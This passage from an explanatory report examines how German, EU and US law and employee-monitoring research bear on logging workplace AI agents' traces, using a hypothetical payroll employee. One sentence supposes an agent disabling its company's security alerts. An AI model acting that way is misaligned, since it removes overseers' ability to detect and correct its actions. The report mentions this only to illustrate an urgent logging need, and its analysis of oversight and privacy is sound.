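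| Incidents | A council member joins the security team in reviewing a flagged trace before anyone accuses an employee. | Only in part. The council can demand information, but would probably have to bargain for a seat in the review |
| New functions | A new function that could monitor staff stays off until both sides have agreed on it. | Yes, if the function really changes what the employer can monitor |

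A December 2024 decision of the Hesse Regional Labour Court casts doubt on whether works councils can enforce rules on data retention. Gehrmann and colleagues report that councils often want agreements to fix deletion periods or storage locations, and that the court held such data protection matters to be outside a council's enforceable rights. An employer can still agree to them voluntarily. If the employer refuses, the council could instead ask for a limit on how far back an analyst may search, since that concerns the monitoring itself.

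The incident clause would help protect Dana from being blamed for an agent's mistake that she had approved. If an agent misleadingly described the first email and she approved the email, a colleague who knows the approval screen might notice the cause sooner than a security analyst would. But the review would also let one more person read her trace, so the clause should let Dana refuse to have the council member present.

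The ban on using the record to rate performance is the most valuable clause for employees and the hardest to enforce, because a manager who has read that someone needed six attempts to explain a task to the agent will remember it at the next appraisal. It is safer to keep managers from seeing the record and to let the council check the log of who looked up names.

The clause on new functions reflects how quickly these products change. A works agreement from the summer of 2026 could have described Claude Enterprise accurately without mentioning smart reports, which became generally available that October. Without such a clause, the employer and the works council would have to argue over whether the old agreement covered the new feature.

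### Article 88 and the limits of an agreement

Article 88 of the GDPR lets member states adopt more specific rules on employees' data, either in law or through collective agreements, which include works agreements. Abraha (2024), in *Bargaining over Workers' Data Rights*, argues that unions and works councils should use this power because the GDPR does not make clear what its central terms mean at work. He cites a 2023 ruling in which an administrative court in Hanover allowed Amazon to track individual workers' activity constantly, against the view of the regional data protection authority. The authority appealed. Later in 2023, the French data protection authority, the CNIL, fined Amazon in France.

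Abraha recommends that agreements rule out some uses in advance, including emotion detection and the monitoring of conversations with union representatives. He also recommends that agreements guarantee employees' representatives a role in data protection impact assessments. The GDPR requires employers to seek the representatives' views only "where appropriate", and employers decide when that is.

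In December 2024, the CJEU ruled in case C-65/23 that a works agreement under Article 88 cannot justify processing that the GDPR would otherwise forbid. A German company had tested the personnel software Workday with real employees' data, which it sent to its parent company's server in the United States. A works agreement allowed it to transfer items such as names and work telephone numbers, but the company also sent salaries, home addresses, marital status and tax numbers, and an employee sued.

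The CJEU held that a works agreement must comply with the whole GDPR, including the rules on necessity, legal basis and sensitive data, and that national courts must be able to review the agreement fully. The court would not let any discretion the employer and works council have over what is necessary weaken the GDPR's requirements. The company had argued that judges should leave them some discretion because they know their workplace best.

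In May 2025 the Federal Labour Court awarded the employee €200 because he had lost control of data that the agreement did not cover. The court did not decide whether the agreement was valid, because he had stopped disputing the transfer of the data it did cover.

A works council agreement can commit the employer to record less than the GDPR allows, but it cannot authorise more. If Dana's works council agreed that the company could keep every prompt for ten years, she could still challenge the storage as unnecessary. But a negotiated agreement is useful evidence that the employer considered employees' interests and set up safeguards.

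### Can an employer use unlawful records to dismiss someone?

If an employer monitors agents without the works council's consent and dismisses an employee for misconduct it finds, German labour courts do not automatically exclude the unlawfully obtained evidence. They ask whether using it in court would itself unjustifiably intrude on the employee's fundamental rights. Two decisions of the Federal Labour Court show how courts apply this test.

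In 2017 the court considered the case of a web developer whose employer had installed a keylogger on his work computer. The program recorded every keystroke and regularly took screenshots. When the company confronted him with the results, he admitted that he had programmed a computer game and done some work for his father's business, and it dismissed him. The court refused to consider the keylogger data because the company had no concrete suspicion against him when it began recording. The company had told staff that it would log internet traffic and the use of its systems, but this did not lead them to expect that it would record every keystroke.

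In 2023 the court allowed the evidence. A foundry suspected a worker of leaving the site before a shift he was later paid for, and relied on footage from a gate camera marked by a sign. The court held that a labour court generally has to consider recordings from open surveillance that show deliberate misconduct, even if the employer did not fully comply with data protection law. It sent the case back to the lower court to examine the footage.

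The same judgment limits what a works agreement can achieve. The foundry's agreement restricted the use of recorded data, but the court held that an employer and a works council have no power to forbid a judge from considering evidence. An employer's failure to obtain the council's consent does not by itself make evidence inadmissible. A clause stating that "traces may not be used in dismissal proceedings" would bind the company in its dealings with the council, but might not help Dana in court.

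Suppose the payroll company had told everyone that it logs agents' database queries, and the log showed Dana ordering the agent to send salaries to a competitor. A court would probably consider the log, even if the company had kept it for too long. If the company had secretly stored every employee's prompts and then searched them for reasons to dismiss her, the case would be closer to the keylogger case. A company that announced "we log AI use" and then read the text of prompts would fall between the two. No ruling on agent traces yet settles how a court would treat it, but the 2017 decision suggests that a vague notice gives an employer little protection.

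Under these rules, a works council can help Dana most by using its co-determination rights before the company starts recording, because a judge will probably consider an openly kept log that shows serious misconduct.

### The dispute over delay

German employers object that reaching agreement takes too long. In September 2026 their national association, the BDA, demanded a reform of the Works Constitution Act, as Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Arbeitgeber* ("Employers") reports. The BDA wants deadlines for negotiations, and it wants employers to be able to decide provisionally in especially urgent cases, without waiting for the council or the conciliation committee. Its president, Rainer Dulger, argued that delays to digitalisation eventually lead to job losses. Luther complains that some works councils obstruct software just to exercise their rights.

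The argument is somewhat persuasive for agents. If a company learned that an agent had disabled the company's security alerts, it would want more detailed logging the same day. German courts have held that co-determination applies even to urgent matters and have allowed for exceptions only in real emergencies, such as a fire. However, the BDA's examples were new work equipment and rules on health protection, and it did not cite a security measure that a works council had delayed.

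There is little evidence on how long negotiations over AI take. Covington warns that conciliation often causes "substantial delays" without quantifying them, and Orrick's *German Government Reform Package* (2026) says that co-determination can delay digital projects. German law gives a labour court about a month to appoint a chair of the conciliation committee when the two sides cannot agree on one, but sets no deadline for the committee's decision. In France, the staff committee normally has one month to give its opinion, or two if it calls in an expert, after which the employer may proceed. The French limits show that a law can make participation predictable, though they apply to a committee that cannot block the employer's plans.

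A company can also plan for urgent cases in the agreement. The payroll company and its council could allow the security team to turn on full recording for up to seven days after a serious incident, if the team tells the council within a day and records only the agents involved. This would give the employer the speed that the BDA is asking for, within limits the council had set in advance. It would not shorten the first negotiation, which a company has to finish before it introduces the agent.

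The German government has taken up part of the employers' request. In July 2026, its *Ein Programm für Aufschwung und Beschäftigung* (2026) ("A programme for recovery and employment") promised to make it simpler and faster to introduce software and updates "in line with" the works council's rights. It asked employers and unions to propose by mid-October how to do this. They have since agreed on a common position on AI's opportunities for the economy, but not on co-determination, according to *DGB und BDA einigen sich bei KI-Papier nicht auf Mitbestimmung* (2026) ("DGB and BDA fail to agree on co-determination in AI paper"), a news report from December.

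The unions want change in the opposite direction. In February 2026, the German union federation DGB called for new rules on co-determination because companies often introduce AI badly, in its newsletter *KI in der Arbeitswelt* ("AI in the world of work"). IG Metall answered the BDA by saying that works councils protect employees' health and rights and should become stronger (Ostfriesen-Zeitung, *IG Metall*). Klengel, who directs a labour law institute at the unions' research foundation, doubts that works councils can manage the risks of AI alone and wants standards that apply beyond the individual company (*Heute diskutieren über die Lösungen von morgen*, "Discussing tomorrow's solutions today", 2026).

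Most German employees have no works council to negotiate for them. A study by the German Economic Institute, which is close to employers, found that only seven percent of establishments have one, mainly large companies. Works councils represented about one in three private-sector employees, down from one in two in 1996. If Dana worked for a small payroll firm without one, her employer could introduce the same agent with the same logs without having to negotiate. She would have to rely on her individual rights under the GDPR and be willing to use them against her employer.

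## What protects employees in the United States?

If Dana worked in the United States, no general law like the GDPR would require her employer to justify keeping her trace. Private employers may generally monitor the systems they own, and only exceptions to that rule protect employees. Hayley Tsukayama of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital privacy group, told the Associated Press that people should expect some monitoring on a machine issued by their workplace.

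The Constitution gives public employees some protection against unreasonable searches, but it does not bind private companies. A private employee can sue for invasion of privacy under state law if she had a reasonable expectation of privacy, which a company policy can easily remove. Even a company's promise of privacy may not create that expectation. In *Smyth v. Pillsbury* (1996), a manager said his company had assured staff that it would not intercept their emails or use them as grounds for dismissal. The company then dismissed him over emails he sent to his supervisor. A federal court in Pennsylvania threw out his claim because he had no reasonable expectation of privacy in messages he sent over the company's system. In *Bărbulescu*, by contrast, the European Court of Human Rights found a violation even though the company had banned personal use of its computers.

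*Workplace Surveillance and Insider Threat Risk Management* (Gelman, Hastings and colleagues, 2026) reviews 120 sources on employee monitoring and describes American workplace privacy law as a patchwork with large gaps. The federal parts of that law long predate AI agents.

### When an agent reads a colleague's messages

The Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 includes the Wiretap Act, which prohibits intercepting communications in transit, and the Stored Communications Act, which prohibits breaking into a communications service to obtain stored messages.

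Two exceptions allow most monitoring at work. The consent exception permits interception when one party to the communication agrees, and employers usually get this agreement through a policy that staff accept. The provider exception lets a company that runs a communications service authorise access to the messages stored on it. In *Fraser v. Nationwide* (2003), a federal appeals court applied this exception to an insurer that had searched a salesman's email on its own server. For messages in transit, the provider exception covers only what is necessary to run the service or protect the provider's rights and property.

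These exceptions probably cover Dana's instructions to a company agent. It is less clear whether they cover messages the agent reads from people who never used it. For example, Dana might ask the agent to find out when the new employees joined, and it might search everything her account can open.

- If it reads an email from Priya to Dana, Dana can authorise that herself, because she was the intended recipient.
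- If it reads a conversation between Priya and Martin in a shared folder, Dana's permission is not enough. The company would have to authorise the access as the provider, or rely on Priya's acceptance of its policy. If Microsoft or Slack stores the messages, it is less clear that the employer is the provider, so consent matters more.
- If it transcribes a live call, the Wiretap Act applies. Dana's consent is enough under federal law, but California and several other states require everyone on a confidential call to agree.
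- If it opens Dana's private webmail because she left it logged in on her work laptop, the company's authority over its own systems does not help.

Gelman and colleagues cite a New York case that resembles the last example, *Pure Power Boot Camp v. Warrior Fitness Boot Camp*. The court found that a fitness company violated the Stored Communications Act by accessing a former employee's personal email accounts, and it restricted the company's use of those emails in the lawsuit. An employer that gives an agent control of a browser should therefore keep the agent out of employees' personal accounts.

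The Act is also poorly suited to an agent's mistakes, because it punishes intentional access. If the agent opened Priya's folder by mistake while looking for a date, perhaps neither Dana nor the company intended it. Priya's words would still be in the trace, where an analyst could read them.

### Pay complaints and organising

The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 protects employees who act together over pay or working conditions, whether or not they have a union. It covers most private-sector employees but excludes supervisors, so it would protect Dana and probably not Martin.

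The Act probably does not protect Dana if she asks the company's agent to draft a complaint about her own overtime and is acting only for herself. It probably does protect her if she asks for a message inviting Priya and others to raise the problem together, because the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), which enforces the Act, treats an attempt to start group action as protected even if nobody joins. The agent is not an employee, so a conversation with it is not collective activity in itself, and protection depends on the purpose of the draft.

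Employees' right to organise generally does not entitle them to use the company's software to do it. In *Caesars Entertainment* (2019), the NLRB held that an employer may generally reserve its computer systems for business, unless employees have no other reasonable way to communicate at work, but may not single out union messages. A payroll company could limit its AI agent to payroll work, as long as it did not enforce that rule only against people who complain about pay.

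Employers also may not spy on organising, or give employees the impression that they are. A general security log that happens to contain Dana's draft is probably lawful, but instructing a monitor to flag every session that mentions a union would be much harder to defend. The log could even help Dana if the company dismissed her a week later. She would have to show that it knew about her organising, and a record that Martin had opened the trace would be good evidence.

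In October 2022 Jennifer Abruzzo, then the NLRB's general counsel and top prosecutor, proposed that the Board go further. It would presume a violation whenever an employer's monitoring, taken as a whole, would tend to discourage a reasonable employee from protected activity, and the employer would then have to justify the monitoring. Logging every prompt under the employee's name might well have met that standard. William Cowen, the acting general counsel, withdrew the proposal in February 2025, before the Board had adopted it.

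The ban on spying still applies after the withdrawal, but the office no longer supports a broader rule on automated monitoring. An employee who objects to agent logs therefore has to rely on decisions about older methods, such as cameras and supervisors watching union meetings. She has a good case if the employer was looking for organisers, but a weak one if it records everybody for security.

### Notice laws, and one state that goes further

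Several states have added rules of their own. The table shows whether each law limits what an employer may collect or only requires notice.

| Law | Does it limit collection? | Main rule |
|---|---|---|
| New York, Civil Rights Law section 52-c | No, notice only | The employer gives written notice on hiring, the employee acknowledges it, and the employer posts it at work |
| Connecticut, Public Act 26-73, in force since 1 October 2026 | No, notice only | The notice must describe the types of monitoring and the places where it may happen |
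| Delaware, title 19, section 705 | No, notice only | The employer gives a notice on each day of use, or a single notice that the employee acknowledges |
| Maine, section 620-A, in force since 29 July 2026 | Partly | Notice, plus limits on monitoring at home and on personal devices |
| California Consumer Privacy Act | Yes | Collection must be reasonably necessary and proportionate, and employees have rights over their data |
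| California AB 1883, from 1 January 2027 | Yes, in two areas | Employers may not use AI surveillance tools to infer emotions or collect data from the nervous system |
| California SB 947, signed in September 2026 | No, it limits use | Employers may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone |

The notice can be very general. Under Public.Law's *N.Y. Civil Rights Law Section 52-C*2*, an employer need only tell employees that any email or internet use may be monitored "at any and all times and by any lawful means". Dana could sign this without learning that an agent's log includes the time she takes to approve an email. Although the statute is meant to protect her, her signature would also help the employer prove consent under the federal wiretap rules.

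New York and Delaware exempt automated processes that manage the type or volume of email or internet traffic, as long as they do not target a particular person and serve only to maintain or protect the system. The exemption in the Delaware Code's *Employment Practices* would cover a spam filter, but probably not a trace that an analyst can search by Dana's name.

Connecticut rewrote its law in 2026, and Workplace Privacy Report's *Deadline Imminent for Connecticut's Expanded Electronic Monitoring Law* (2026) advises employers to check whether chatbots, note-taking tools and performance software now require new notices. But the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning the Electronic Surveillance of Employees* (2026) still defines monitoring to cover only information collected "on an employer's premises", so it is unclear whether the law would apply if Dana started the agent from her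 kitchen at 21:47. An employer may also skip the notice if it has reasonable grounds to suspect misconduct and monitoring may produce evidence of it.

Enforcement is weak in all three states. Delaware's penalty is $100 per violation, and the maximum in New York and Connecticut is $3,000 for a third offence. Connecticut's labour department has collected no such penalties in the last few years, according to a fiscal note from the Connecticut General Assembly. New York's statute gives enforcement to the attorney general and Connecticut's to the Labor Commissioner, although Gelman and colleagues list both states among those where employees can sue.

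Maine's law took effect without the governor's signature, according to the Maine State Legislature's *Disposition of bills and summaries of all laws enacted or finally passed* (2026). Employers must tell applicants about surveillance at the interview and remind current staff in writing every year. The Maine Bureau of Labor Standards' *Maine State Labor Standards* (2026) explains that employers may not use audiovisual monitoring in an employee's home or car unless the job requires it. Employees may also refuse to have monitoring apps installed on their own devices, and employers may not punish them for it. Dana could therefore keep the company's monitoring software off her phone, but the company could still log an agent on her work laptop.

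### California

The California Consumer Privacy Act is the closest American equivalent to the GDPR in this area. It applies to larger for-profit businesses and has covered employees' data in full since an exemption expired at the start of 2023. Employees have the same right to notice as other consumers, although Gelman and colleagues write that the Act does not require employers to notify them. Employees can also ask to see, correct or delete their data, subject to exceptions. An employer that kept every prompt indefinitely to catch an occasional misdirected email could struggle to show that this was proportionate.

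Regulations under the Act also require a risk assessment before a business uses automated processing to infer an employee's performance or reliability from systematic observation. From January 2027, a business that lets software replace human judgement in decisions such as promotion or dismissal must notify people and, with exceptions, let them opt out. If Martin reads a report and decides for himself, the opt-out probably does not apply.

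On 30 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed four laws on AI at work, including one on surveillance in bathrooms and one on notices of layoffs caused by automation (Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026)). AB 1883, which bans inferring workers' emotional states, matters most for agent monitors. A monitor that reads Dana's repeated corrections and writes "user frustrated" would infer her emotional state from her communications. ABC News' *California Gov. Gavin Newsom signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) describes the ban as covering predictions from biometric data, but the final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1883* (2026), has no such limit. As worded, California's rule is therefore broader than the EU's ban as the European Commission interprets it.

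The penalty is at most $500 per violation, though Barnes & Thornburg's *California Passes AB 1883 Targeting AI Workplace Surveillance of Employees* (2026) warns that the total could grow quickly if the state counts each use or each employee separately. The law also says it does not prohibit surveillance tools used "to ensure safety". An employer might claim that this provision lets it detect stress for safety reasons, and a court would have to decide.

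An earlier draft of the bill, analysed in the California State Assembly's *AB 1883* (2026), would have banned employers from using surveillance tools to infer that workers were engaging in legally protected activity, such as organising. Successive versions in CalMatters' *AB 1883* (2026) show that lawmakers removed both that ban and a right for employees to sue. Employees whose employer uses a monitor to find organisers must therefore still rely mainly on the federal labour act.

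SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, had a similar history. Newsom vetoed its predecessor, SB 7, in October 2025, saying that it imposed "unfocused notification requirements on any business using even the most innocuous tools", according to HR Dive. Bloomberg Government's *California Governor Vetoes Bill on AI Use in Worker Discipline* (2025) reported that SB 7 would also have prohibited using automated systems to punish workers for unionising or to infer their religion.

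The new law focuses on discipline and dismissal. If an employer relies primarily on an automated system, a person must check the decision against other relevant information. The employee has a right to know that the employer used AI and can ask for the data behind the decision, according to *The California tech bills passed in session's final hours* (2026), an article republished by the California State Senate. In the August draft described by Allwork.Space, these rules would start on 1 July 2027.

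SB 947 would help Dana if a monitor's score cost her the job, because she could ask for the trace and point out that she had refused the first email. The bill would not stop the company from compiling the score or using it to deny her a promotion. It also gives employers a reason to keep more data. The law firm CDF Labor Law (2026) advises employers to make sure they can find and produce the data these systems hold on each worker. California's civil rights regulations have required employers since October 2025 to keep data from automated employment decisions for four years.

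In Merchant (2026), *California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US*, Annette Bernhardt of the UC Berkeley Labor Center called the new laws a breakthrough but said that employers' electronic monitoring is still "the wild west".

### Lawful monitoring can still do harm

Gelman and colleagues, writing from a security perspective, regard insider threats, meaning people who misuse or mishandle the access their job gives them, as the proper target of workplace surveillance. They still conclude that employers should collect only what a documented risk requires. To explain the harm of collecting more, they use legal scholar Daniel Solove's list of privacy harms, several of which apply closely to agent traces.

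One is aggregation, in which separate facts reveal more together than apart. A single trace shows that Dana worked late once, while a year of traces could show when her father's illness began. Another is identification. The paper's example is the bank Barclays, which first gave its managers anonymous figures on time spent at desks and later let them see figures for individuals. An organisation takes the same step when it changes a setting to show names in smart reports.

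The paper's example of exposure is the clothing chain H&M, whose managers in Nuremberg kept notes on employees' health and family problems. The notes became visible on a network drive, and a German regulator fined the company about €35 million. The managers collected these details deliberately, but an agent's log can contain such details because employees explain why a task is urgent.

Gelman and colleagues also argue that collecting too much data harms security, because analysts who receive too many low-value alerts may miss important ones. They want detection tools to use work-related signs and exclude personality traits, protected status and personal activities. Their paper is a literature review, and they acknowledge that the link between less logging and better detection needs testing. Most of the research they cite predates agents, so it cannot show which parts of a trace a security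 team could do without.

### When an opponent asks for the log

A US civil lawsuit can also expose monitoring logs. Each side can demand documents that are relevant to a claim or defence and proportionate to the needs of the case. This process, called discovery, covers electronic records and has no exception for logs that a company collected for safety.

The best-known example involving AI logs is the copyright case by *The New York Times* and other publishers against OpenAI. In May 2025 a judge ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted. The order did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise, and the general duty to preserve new conversations ended that September. The publishers also wanted a sample of 20 million stored conversations to see how often ChatGPT reproduced their articles. OpenAI objected that almost all of the conversations had nothing to do with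 the case, and offered to search the sample and hand over only the relevant ones.

The court ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample with identifying details removed, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in January 2026. The courts found that the smaller sample, the removal of those details and a confidentiality order sufficiently protected users' privacy. The users were not parties to the dispute, and most did not know that their conversations were in the sample.

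Those were mainly consumer conversations, but the same rules of discovery apply to an employer's logs. Suppose one of the fourteen new starters sued the payroll company for pay discrimination. Her lawyers could ask for the agent sessions, including Dana's, that had read or changed the salaries. The company could ask to remove the hospital appointment and restrict who sees the rest, but it could not refuse just because it had promised staff that the log was only for security. If Dana sued, the company's lawyers could search her prompts for anything that weakened her case.

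A short retention period protects employees only if the records are deleted before a dispute. Once a company reasonably expects a lawsuit, it must preserve relevant records, and a court can penalise it for letting an automatic schedule delete them. A trace due for deletion after 30 days may then be kept for years.

### The same smart report in Texas and Germany

Suppose Dana's company wants to give Martin a smart report on his team with names turned on, and to use it in appraisals. In Texas, which has no general statute requiring notice of workplace monitoring, the company could probably do both without telling Dana first. It could not discriminate or use the report to find organisers. Anthropic's guidance against evaluating individuals might be the only written rule that directly addressed using the report in appraisals.

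In New York, the general notice Dana signed when she was hired would probably be enough. In California, the company would have to tell her what it collects, show that the collection was proportionate, and probably carry out a risk assessment. It could still use the report in her appraisal, although from 2027 the report could not describe her as frustrated.

In Germany, the company would first need the works council's agreement, or a conciliation committee's decision, both to produce the report with names and to use it in appraisals. The GDPR would also require the company to justify reading the transcripts.

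An American union has a weaker version of the works council's power. The NLRB held in 1997 that employers must bargain with a union before installing hidden cameras, and the same reasoning could extend to reports on named employees. If bargaining reaches a genuine deadlock, however, the employer can usually go ahead. Only about six percent of private-sector workers belong to a union. Most German workplaces have no works council either, but an employee in Germany could still object to the report and demand a copy of what it contained about her. In Texas, she would generally have to sue before she could demand to see it.

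## How do employees respond to being monitored?

An employee in Texas may have little legal say over an agent's log, but she still decides much of what goes into it. Dana chooses whether to use the company's agent, how much to tell it, and whether to report its mistakes, such as nearly emailing the whole payroll list. If she expects Martin to judge her by the log, she has a reason to move the work to another tool, tell the agent less, and keep quiet about its mistakes. Watching employees too closely could therefore leave the security team knowing less about what agents are doing.

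The evidence for this argument is uneven. Researchers have studied electronic monitoring since the 1980s and how people hide their AI use for a few years, but workplace agents are so new that few studies on either topic cover them.

### Research on monitoring before AI agents

Monitoring does not seem to improve performance on average, though employers often justify it by saying that it does. Ravid, White and colleagues pooled earlier studies in *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers* and found no gain in performance when monitoring had no explicit purpose. Workers had better attitudes when employers monitored openly and less invasively. The final version, published in 2022 and covering 94 samples with about 23,000 people, found no evidence that monitoring improves performance, and found more stress whatever form the monitoring took.

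*The impact of electronic monitoring on employees' job satisfaction, stress, performance* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022) reached similar results from 70 samples. The correlation between monitoring and performance was effectively zero (−0.01). Monitored employees were slightly less satisfied (−0.10) and slightly more stressed (0.11), but correlations of this size explain only about one percent of the differences between people in satisfaction or stress. The harm may be greater where employers add performance targets. The two analyses probably share many studies, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it would be if they were independent.

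Some individual studies link monitoring to better work. *The Invisible Eye?* (Bhave, 2014) found that call-centre employees whose performance was assessed more often handled calls better. *Effect of Electronic Performance Monitoring on Employees' Job Performance* (Zhang, Sun and Jin, 2025) used data collected from 223 employees in China at two points in time. It found that monitoring was associated with better performance, partly through employees' confidence in their own abilities. Both studies measured associations, which could arise because well-run companies monitor more. There is also no agreed measure of how well an employee directs an AI agent, as there is for the quality of a call.

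Monitoring may also make employees more likely to break rules. Chase Thiel of the University of Wyoming and his colleagues first surveyed more than 100 American employees, and those under monitoring reported more rule-breaking, such as stealing equipment or deliberately working slowly. But employers may simply monitor workplaces where people already break rules. The researchers then gave 200 other employees tasks with a chance to cheat, and told half of them that they were under electronic surveillance. That half cheated more. According to *Monitoring Employees Makes Them More Likely to Break Rules*, a downes.ca summary of the researchers' article, monitored people felt less responsible for their conduct.

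If that explanation is right, it matters for agents because employees help oversee them. Dana, for example, stopped the first email herself. Someone who assumes that a monitor will catch any mistake might read the next draft less carefully. Thiel's team did not test this, and cheating on a short task for researchers is very different from approving an agent's email. EQ Consultants' *Monitoring Employees Makes Them More Likely to Break Rules* explains that the team also found a weaker effect among employees who felt fairly treated, so monitoring may not have the same result in every company.

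### When an evaluator can see the use of AI

In *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2025) tested whether people use AI less when someone who matters to their career can see them using it. He hired 450 American freelancers on the job platform Upwork to sort images into categories. After each answer, they saw an AI recommendation and could change their answer to match it. A personnel specialist would then help choose 30 percent of the workers for a second job at double the pay. Some workers knew the specialist would see only their accuracy, while others knew she would also see how often they had changed their answers.

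Workers whose choices were visible switched to the AI's answer in 26.2 percent of cases, compared with 30.5 percent for the rest. This lowered their accuracy from 79.1 to 76.4 percent, even though they knew the specialist was looking for accuracy. A third group learned that the specialist had been reassured about their strong track records, but they also relied less on the AI.

Their fear was reasonable. When Almog rehired some workers to rate others, the raters penalised three extra uses of the AI's advice slightly more than one wrong answer, even though their own pay depended on picking an accurate partner.

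The freelancers could respond only by following the AI less often, so the experiment cannot show what people do when they have another tool. If an employee uses the company's agent less, the employer loses productivity but not oversight, because there is less agent activity to supervise. The employer loses oversight if the employee uses AI just as much but does so where the employer cannot see it.

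*When Less Is More* (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) reports a different response at a real employer, a Chinese medical-device company. The study used the full text and time of every query that about 5,000 employees sent to the company's internal AI assistant. In the first month after launch, only 14.8 percent of employees had tried it. The company then required everyone to send 200 queries a month, with a warning for the first failure and a fine of about two percent of monthly pay for repeated ones.

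Employees met the target of 200 queries a month, but often with filler. Among those who used the assistant, 12 percent sent exactly 200 queries and 95 percent sent no more than 220. Many queries came in a rush at the end of the month. The researchers classified 31 percent of queries as filler because they were exact repeats or unrelated to work. When some branches lowered the target to 100, queries fell by about 30 percent, with filler making up roughly nine-tenths of the drop, and monthly sales per salesperson rose by 7 percent. Because branches switched at different times, the researchers could compare employees under the two targets in the same month.

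In this study, measuring AI use drew employees to the approved tool rather than driving them to unapproved ones. But it also made the log less reliable as evidence of their work. Anyone looking for misuse would have had to search through thousands of queries that employees had written only to be counted. The study concerns a chat assistant and a minimum quota. It cannot show how employees would have behaved without logging, because the company logged everyone throughout.

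Another AI often reads an agent's trace, and this may also change how employees behave. For *When an AI Judges Your Work*, Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026) paid 208 people on the research platform Prolific in November 2024 to write captions for 20 images. They told about half that ChatGPT would grade the captions and the others that a graduate student would. People who expected the AI grader wrote longer captions (251 characters on average, against 229) in less time, but the captions were of lower quality relative to their length.

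They were also about twice as likely to use outside tools, an increase of 9.7 percentage points. The researchers measured this mainly by whether people pasted text into the form, which is an imperfect sign. The result suggests that workers take less care and rely more on other software when they believe no person will read what they write. But everyone in the experiment expected an assessment, so it didn't test how people work without monitoring. The participants were also writing for a grader, while Dana writes for an agent that has to carry out her request.

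### Moving work out of sight

*"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?* (Cha, Jackson and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest accounts of employees hiding AI tools from their employers. It draws on interviews with 39 blind and low-vision software professionals in 2024 and early 2025. Eight worked at companies that banned generative AI, and five of those eight said they used it secretly. Three participants used it on personal laptops to keep it off company machines. One participant, who sometimes supervised colleagues, had noticed such use and ignored it.

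These people had strong reasons to break the rules. AI could describe a colleague's screenshot or find a missing bracket in a thousand lines of code, a task that might otherwise take a day with a screen reader. It also let some of them keep their disability private from clients and colleagues. One participant had lost several contracts after disclosing his. A log full of requests to describe screenshots would reveal the disability to whoever reads it.

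The study shows that a ban on AI can push work onto devices where the employer has no record of it. It cannot show how common this is, since the researchers recruited participants through their own contacts, mailing lists and referrals. It also doesn't isolate the effect of logging, because an employee who is allowed to use an approved agent under supervision has much less reason to hide it than someone whose company allows no AI at all.

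Other employees hide their use of AI from colleagues to protect their professional image. Xia, Constantinides and colleagues (2026), in *If You're Very Clever, No One Knows You've Used It*, interviewed 19 people in fields such as law, IT and the creative industries who used AI at work every week. Some regarded removing the signs of AI from a document as proof of their expertise. The researchers conclude that this reduces transparency and gives colleagues fewer chances to learn from one another. However, if the employee wrote the document with the company's own AI tool, the employer's log is still complete. The interviews excluded people whose employers banned AI.

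Surveys suggest that many employees hide their use of AI and that shadow AI is common. Canale and Soulis cite the 2025 global survey of 48,000 people. Among employees who use AI at work, 70 percent said they use free public tools and 42 percent said they use tools from their employer, with some using both. About 61 percent said they had avoided revealing that they used AI. These are probably the best available figures because the survey was large and international, but people may not report rule-breaking honestly.

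Many of the other figures come from companies with something to sell:

- Harmonic Security, which sells software for controlling employees' use of AI, found that 64.5 percent of activity on personal and free AI accounts was for work, as TechRadar reports.
- PagerDuty, which sells software for running IT systems, found that two-thirds of workers use unapproved AI tools, according to Hale (2026), in *New study claims most of us are now using unauthorized AI tools*.
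- WalkMe, which sells software that guides employees through workplace applications, surveyed more than 1,000 American workers, and Lichtenberg (2025) reports that 48.8 percent had hidden their use of AI to avoid judgment.
- Ivanti, which sells IT management and security software, found that nearly a third of workers keep their AI use secret from their employer, according to Fortune (2025).

Harmonic Security has the most direct interest in a high figure, because it sells customers a way to see the hidden activity it counts. NordLayer has a similar interest. *Businesses can now see how employees actually use AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) covers both NordLayer's warning about dozens of unapproved chatbots and the product it sells to find them. The companies also choose the questions and decide what counts as unapproved, though their commercial interest does not make the numbers false.

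Surveyed workers give several reasons for hiding their AI use, and fear of being logged is not prominent among them. In Ivanti's survey, the most common reason, given by 36 percent, was to keep a "secret advantage" over colleagues. Many workers in a Deloitte survey worried that managers would think AI could do their jobs (Woollacott, 2026, *Workers are so keen on using AI at work that they're paying*). This worry is more closely related to surveillance, because a detailed trace would show a manager how much of the work the agent did.

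Convenience may explain much of the rest. In Harmonic's data, 45.6 percent of personal AI activity takes place on accounts that companies pay for, and people hiding from their employer would probably not ask personal questions there. CIO Influence reports that people used every tool for much the same mix of tasks, which suggests that they use whichever one is already open.

No published study appears to have tested whether logging AI agents' activity changes which tools employees choose. The claim that agent monitoring drives work to shadow AI is therefore an inference from evidence about other situations. The closest field evidence may be Houeix's study of taxis in Senegal, which Almog cites. Drivers in that study were slower to adopt digital payments when the technology let taxi owners see their transactions. They could easily use cash instead, which leaves no record.

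Dana would find a chatbot on her phone less convenient than the approved agent for payroll work, because it cannot open the payroll database and she would have to copy the data out herself. She could more easily move tasks that need no company data to the chatbot, such as asking how tax codes work or drafting an awkward message to Martin. Reviewers would learn a lot about her from those sessions but little about whether agents are safe, so losing them would hardly hurt oversight.

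The greater danger is that an employee runs an unapproved agent on her work laptop, where it can reach company files. *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (2026), a paper on critical infrastructure, warns that personal accounts and consumer tools make it harder for an organisation to see and audit AI use. Detection software may reveal such an agent, but the company would still have no record of what it did. Even a small shift to unapproved agents could matter, because the unrecorded runs would include those that employees least wanted anyone to examine.

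### Vaguer instructions and unreported errors

Employees can also stay with the approved agent and tell it less, though evidence for this is thin. One participant interviewed by Cha and colleagues worked for a company that allowed only selected models. When asking the employer for permission, this person kept the description "quite generic" for fear that a full explanation would lead to restrictions. The interview does not show that the participant also gave the AI vaguer instructions.

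Employees can only be so vague, since an agent with poor instructions does poor work. Some omissions would also be harmless. If Dana were warned that managers may read prompts, she might leave out both the hospital and her request about Martin, but only the missing request would hurt oversight.

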